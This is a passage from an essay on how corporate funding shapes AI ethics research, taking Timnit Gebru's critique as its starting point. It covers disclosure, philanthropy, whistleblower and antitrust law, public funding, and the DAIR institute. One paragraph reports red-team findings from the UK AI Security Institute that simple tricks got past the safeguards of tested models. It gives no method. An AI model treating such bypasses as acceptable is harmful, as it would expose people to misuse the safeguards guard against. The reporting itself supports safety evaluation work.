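WIRED's essay *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020), published weeks after her dismissal, argued that corporate-funded research "can never be divorced from the realities of power". "Never" is too strong, since critical research has also come from people and venues with company ties. Gebru wrote Gender Shades while employed by Microsoft. The conference that published the Stochastic Parrots paper had Google as a sponsor in each of its first three years. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and some of the people who measured ties in social media research declared ties of their own.

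Bosten and Kleinberg made the same point more cautiously. They wrote that a conflict of interest is not necessarily a problem, but cited evidence from other fields that it often is. Studies paid for by drug companies tend to favour those companies' products, and nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as those with no industry funding. AI research lacks a comparable body of evidence, so the case that company money biases its findings rests largely on analogy with other fields.

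Google has itself treated funding as a reason to question research when it suited the company. In 2017 a watchdog called the Campaign for Accountability published a critical report on Google's payments to academics. Google questioned the work because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group. It is as reasonable to ask about Google's funding of academics as it was for Google to ask about Oracle's funding of the watchdog.

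Bias can also enter through choices that are each defensible on their own. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's 2025 essay gives an example from Meta, where a study of Facebook's benefits used a more lenient statistical test than a study of its possible harms. In the first study, Meta's researchers looked at well-being and accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10 percent of the time. In the second, Meta and outside academics looked at possible harm to democracy in the 2020 US election and corrected for the number of outcomes they examined, which is good practice. They found that people who left the platform were 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Trump. That result failed their test but would have passed the one used for well-being.

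Company funding can shift a field's literature without changing any researcher's mind, as it did in the invented example. The field therefore still has a problem even if, as another defence of this funding holds, companies give money to people who already agree with them. The sugar industry, for example, funded Harvard researchers who were already convinced that fat caused heart disease. The researchers said the money made no difference to their work, and they may well have been right.

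But it weakens Gebru's third premise. A company that picks sympathetic researchers doesn't need to threaten anyone, and these studies counted ties and topics, not withdrawn grants. The clearest case of funder retaliation in Abdalla and Abdalla's paper comes from the tobacco industry. Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting an annual law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect a grant leaves no trace, so Gebru's fear is reasonable but hard to confirm.

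### Access and disclosure

Academics often have a practical reason to work with companies. Advanced AI needs data and computing power that few universities can afford. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies guard as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team rejected an "absolute firewall" between industry and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and can help turn their ideas into products.

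But companies can set conditions. In the 2020 election project, Meta had to approve every experiment, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms, and the published papers did not at first disclose them. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. In an earlier project, Meta gave academics a dataset that lacked nearly half of the users with known political preferences, and the academics discovered this only after publishing several papers. There is no sign that Meta left the users out on purpose, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

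A company can also take away access to its data. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. For researchers whose work depends on that data, this may be a more effective threat than the loss of a grant. A company can also use it against researchers who have never taken its money.

If collaboration with companies is unavoidable, disclosing it may be enough, but many researchers do not. In the social media study, fewer than half of the papers with company ties disclosed them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen authors of an article on AI policy had undisclosed company affiliations, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. In language technology, the main conference organisation did not require a disclosure statement. Bosten and Kleinberg proposed adding a checkbox to the submission form, which would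 take almost no effort. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team wanted journals to extend the duty to disclose to editors and reviewers, and to punish people who ignore it.

These proposals are sensible and would let readers judge a paper with its funding in mind. But they would not undo industrial selection, because disclosure does not fund the papers that nobody had the money to write. In the invented example, all 40 company-funded papers could state their funding on the first page, and design would still make up only 42 percent of the field.

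Abdalla and Abdalla therefore wanted financial independence for anyone who claims to study the effects of these companies' technology on society. They suggested separating AI ethics from computer science departments, which could keep taking company money for technical work. Financial independence would be hard to achieve if past ties counted, because only one of the 33 ethics researchers whose records Abdalla and Abdalla could establish would qualify. A rule limited to current funding would be more practical and would still remove the most direct pressure.

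### Does philanthropy offer a way out?

Gebru argued that Big Tech's leaders control philanthropy too, so foundations may not be an independent alternative. The best-documented example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, who cite reporting by The Intercept, Schmidt received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. He also asked Joichi Ito, formerly of the MIT Media Lab, whether to fund a particular professor. In a separate case, Schmidt cited a paper when writing to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

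So a man who made his fortune at Google has helped choose which critics of the industry get money. This supports a weaker claim than Gebru's, because it does not show that he influenced what they wrote or that people like him control philanthropy as a whole. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Omidyar Network, whose founder made his fortune at eBay, funded work by Strauss and colleagues that criticised five leading AI companies. The largest funders that Gnewuch and Ruas identified were public bodies in Europe.

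A more general objection is that every funder creates dependence, so if dependence alone discredited research, it would discredit nearly all of it. A foundation can lose interest in a subject and a ministry can dislike a result, so Gebru's third premise applies to them as much as to Google. DAIR itself has relied on foundation grants.

Funders differ, though, in what they stand to lose. A study that leads to tighter regulation of Facebook could cost Meta a lot of money and would cost the Sloan Foundation very little. A donor whose wealth is still in technology shares falls somewhere in between. The number of funders a researcher has also matters. A group with three unrelated backers can risk offending one, while a group with a single backer has to think about its staff's salaries, as Gebru said.

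Having several funders helps less if they all think alike. Silva and Oduro describe AI safety as a community with shared commitments and overlapping sources of money. Foundations that sincerely believe in one set of risks will fund the people who study those risks, and those people will publish more. If a well-meaning foundation replaced the company in the invented example, design papers would still fall to 42 percent.

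## Labour law, antitrust and public funding as remedies

Foundations have their own agendas, so new donors would not be enough. Gebru's remedies start with the people who still work for the companies.

### Labour protection

Researchers are more likely to report harm if their employer cannot punish them for it. In the op-ed, Gebru praised California's Silenced No More Act, which the governor had signed two months earlier, and wanted other places to copy it. The act limits what a company can write into a settlement or severance agreement. A worker who settles a claim of racial harassment, for example, must remain free to talk about what happened. Departing workers also keep the right to discuss other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful.

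The act does not cover research findings unless they reveal something unlawful. The Stochastic Parrots paper described problems that were not illegal, so the act would not have stopped Google from ordering its withdrawal.

Gebru had another reason to want laws against discrimination. At a 2021 conference, as Brown reports in *Ex-Google researcher*, she said that people from marginalised groups are often the ones who see how a technology could hurt people like them and who press hardest on the issue. A company that drives them out loses their warnings. She also wanted stronger labour law so that researchers could organise, and pointed to the Google staff whose protests had led the company to drop a military drone contract.

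Whistleblower law has since developed further, though mostly to prevent catastrophes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the group were not yet illegal.

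California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to managers or the authorities. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would not protect a researcher who reports that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English.

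European Union law covers more of Gebru's field. A 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to breaches of its own rules from August 2026. Those rules cover hiring software and other uses that risk discrimination. But the worker must still be reporting a breach, and the directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act.

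The United States has no comparable federal law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect workers who report security lapses, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill. As of June 2026, it had not advanced since the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025.

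In October 2026, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at any workplace the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees. The FTC polices deceptive business practices in most industries. The bill was introduced as a film about Frances Haugen reached cinemas, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

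So far, quitting in public has had a quicker effect than any of these bills. The Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 was a large part of why three senators began negotiating an AI safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But a researcher who resigns loses a job, and the effect depends on press interest.

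None of these laws gives an employee the right to publish a paper, which is what Gebru's dispute was about. A law that did would amount to tenure at a private company, and Google could get around it by not hiring likely critics. The tighter control that Cayce Savage described at Meta after Haugen's leak suggests that this worry is realistic. Retaliation is also hard to prove, because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal.

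A ban on agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign would avoid most of these problems. Companies would still control the research they pay for, and the ban would not have saved Gebru's job, but former employees could tell the public what they had seen.

### Antitrust

Antitrust action could help researchers indirectly. If the industry had more employers of similar size, a researcher Google dismissed could find comparable work elsewhere. A single company would also find it harder to fund a large share of a field, or to cut academics off from data that nobody else holds.

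American courts have only partly supported antitrust action against Big Tech. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. A year later he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google also held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's case against Meta, ruling that the company had no monopoly in social networking now that TikTok and YouTube compete with it. In January 2026 Google appealed the search ruling and the FTC appealed the Meta ruling.

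The European Union fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 for antitrust violations, according to a video published with Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Google's parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the fine came to about one day's revenue.

These cases were about prices, contracts and rivals, not research. Academics get nothing even from Mehta's data-sharing order, which benefits competing search companies.

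A more basic objection is that smaller companies would have products to protect too. OpenAI was small compared with Google in 2021, and its staff later accused it of holding back unwelcome economic findings. Competition can also make secrecy worse, as it did at DeepMind. A small company may have no ethics team at all, whereas Google's search business was so profitable that it could afford a dozen researchers who brought in no revenue.

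Breaking up Big Tech companies would reduce their power to suppress research more than their motive to do so. A company with a tenth of Google's money could still dismiss its own critics, but it would struggle to influence what a whole discipline studies. Antitrust therefore addresses Gebru's worry about universities and governments better than it addresses what happened to her at Google.

### Public money

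Gebru wants research money that comes from neither companies nor the armed forces. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), a June 2026 interview for Scientific American, she called this the "number-one thing" that American science needs to change.

The main American attempt to give academics their own computing power is the National AI Research Resource, which offers them data, software and time on powerful machines. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. A year later the government started a much smaller pilot that relied heavily on donations. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and support, Microsoft promised $20 million in credits, and Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also joined. The *NAIRR Pilot Inaugural Annual Meeting Final Report*, from a meeting in February 2025, describes progress in widening access to AI resources,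 but a professor who uses Microsoft's credits to study Microsoft's products still depends on the company.

Public grants for AI research often involve companies. The National Science Foundation, the Department of Agriculture and their partners have funded 25 AI institutes, according to NITRD's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*. Amazon and Google helped pay for the institutes that the foundation announced in 2021.

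Federal support has also become less reliable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the country "seems set on destroying its public research funding system" (Fortune, 2025). FedScoop reported that one of the 25 institutes, which worked on trustworthy AI for weather forecasting, did not get its funding renewed in 2025. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal described an oceanographer who partly relied on discretionary money from companies to get through delays in federal funding. He doesn't work on AI, but an AI researcher in the same position would find many companies willing to help.

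Canada's public funding has been steadier. Its national AI strategy is in its ninth year and supports three institutes, in Alberta, Québec and Ontario, according to CIFAR, which runs the strategy. But Google was also an early sponsor of the Ontario institute.

### A government laboratory that needs the companies

Governments also have agendas, as Gebru accepts when she rejects military direction of research. The UK's AI Security Institute shows both the benefits and the limits of public funding. The government set it up in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its staff work for the state, so no AI company can dismiss them.

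The institute has published findings unfavourable to the companies. In May 2024 it reported that simple tricks could get all five models it had tested to answer harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had examined. It also reported a result more favourable to developers. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

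But the May 2024 report identified the models only by colours, such as Red and Purple, so the public learned that leading models were easy to misuse but not whose they were. Companies give the institute early access voluntarily, and one that felt badly treated could refuse the next time. The institute's staff therefore depend on the companies for access, though not for employment or pay. A legal duty to admit outside examiners would help. The bill that Baeza Garcia describes, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models.

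The government also influences what the institute studies. When it changed the name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said staff would focus on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on freedom of speech. This leaves little room for research on the kinds of discrimination that Gebru studies. Companies have also contributed money. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the backers of a £15 million fund for alignment research that the institute launched in July 2025, as was Schmidt Sciences, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies.

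The institute has government backing but a small budget. According to LawAI (2026), the institute, the European AI Office and the American testing centre CAISI each have a smaller annual budget than the pay reportedly offered to one AI researcher. CAISI's budget is roughly $10 million a year, a twentieth of that offer.

A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also treat them leniently, though it has less to lose than they do from an unwelcome finding. It could limit ministers' influence by fixing the research budget for several years and having panels of scientists award the grants, as many research councils already do, though ministers would still decide the total.

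### DAIR, Gebru's own alternative

Gebru's fourth premise was that critics of harmful technology lack the time and money to build something different, and with DAIR she tried to give them both. It started with $3.7 million, according to TNW's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) named the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center as funders, and Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* added the Rockefeller Foundation. The money was enough to hire five researchers over the following year.

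The institute's first project mapped the legacy of apartheid in South Africa, where the old regime had forced Black, Coloured and Indian people into townships on the edges of cities. In *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wanted to use satellite images to measure how these neighbourhoods were changing. The official census areas put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, so ten graduate students who had grown up around the country went through 1,655 places and marked the townships, often checking with relatives who lived there. The team combined their answers with the locations of 12.5 million buildings and trained a program to distinguish wealthy areas, poorer areas, non-residential areas and empty land.

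They then compared images of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, from 2011 and 2017. They estimated that about 90 percent of vacant land had stayed vacant. Of the land that developers had built on, about 60 percent had become wealthy housing and about 30 percent poorer housing. Tech Brew wrongly reported that most of the vacant land had become wealthy housing. The team had no labelled data for 2017, so it could not say how accurate its estimates were.

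The project is good evidence of what a small group can do. An American organisation had spent $1.3 million on a similar dataset for an area about a seventh the size of South Africa. The project also shows how hard it is to be independent of the companies. Google had given Raesetje Sefala, the lead researcher, a research award and free computing, and Nvidia had provided a prize. Another author, Nyalleng Moorosi, worked at Google at the time and later joined DAIR. Sefala's two years of work began before the institute existed, so this is weak evidence about DAIR's own fundraising, but the institute's first result still depended partly on Big Tech's money.

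Gebru later told Communications of the ACM that work like Sefala's is very difficult to publish in machine learning. Sefala's main innovation was a method for building a dataset, while the field tends to reward new algorithms. A leading conference still accepted the paper in a track for datasets. DAIR now offers the data free for non-commercial use, and Al Jazeera interviewed Sefala about how townships are still expanding.

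By late 2025 DAIR listed 24 people on its website. Thirteen were staff and fellows, some part-time, and the rest were students, outside academics and advisers. Few company laboratories would hire a team like this one, which included former Google researchers as well as a journalist who has negotiated the release of kidnapped refugees, a former Amazon delivery driver and an organiser of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

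DAIR's research reflects who works there. The institute announced on social media that it had published *Driven Down*, a report on how workplace technology helps Amazon underpay workers and evade responsibility for their working conditions. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist, leads a project in which people who label data for AI systems investigate their own workplaces.

*Data for Change* lists 22 DAIR projects as of September 2025. Nine are about exposing harm and countering hype, six are about new kinds of technology, four develop better ways of doing research, and three gather data that marginalised groups can use to press for change. More than half of the projects are something other than criticism, which suggests that critics can do constructive work when someone pays for it. But much of this work is research methods and ideas for future technology, and few of the projects have produced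 tools that people use every day.

DAIR still depends on philanthropy. It had planned to earn more of its income from consulting, but its website says it lacks the capacity to offer services. The Ford Foundation granted it $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026 (*General Support*), and the MacArthur Foundation granted it $800,000 over 22 months from 2025 (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*), a total of about $1.15 million a year. Both grants cover general running costs, so DAIR can choose its own projects, but it has to keep persuading foundations to renew them.

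### What a small institute can study

When DAIR launched, Olson doubted that such a small group could match the companies' money and talent. DeepMind was paying researchers around $500,000 a year, so DAIR's starting budget would have paid seven of them for a year. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI. The gap has since widened, and the pay offer that LawAI mentions was about 50 times what DAIR started with.

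Gebru thinks small budgets have an advantage. "The constraints breed innovation," she told Satyanarayana. Her example was Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds software to help revive the Māori language. It set up its own small computer cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. Gebru said she had entered computer science because she enjoyed solving problems with the fewest resources, and that the companies now do the opposite.

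The example of Te Hiku supports Gebru's point for tasks such as recognising speech in one language. A broadcaster that its listeners trust can collect recordings that a distant company would struggle to get, and the task doesn't take a giant model. Much AI ethics research, including *Gender Shades* and *Driven Down*, doesn't take one either, and it depends more on contacts and local knowledge than on money.

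Building a general language model is expensive. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models together with their training data, spent $145 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen founded the institute, and in 2025 Nvidia and the National Science Foundation together promised it $152 million. To work at that scale independently of Google, the institute has relied on a technology fortune and a chip company.

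Gebru would question whether anyone needs the largest models. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) reports that she considers big AI data centres not really necessary. But companies have built these models and people use them, so someone outside the companies has to study them whether or not they should exist. Outsiders can test a released model cheaply, and they can examine its inner workings if the developer has published them. They still need a company's permission to study its unreleased models or records of how people use its chatbot.

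More grants would not give independent researchers access to companies' internal data, but a law could. The European Union's Digital Services Act already does this for social media and search engines. It entitles approved researchers to internal data from the largest platforms when they study risks to the public, even if the company dislikes the research question.
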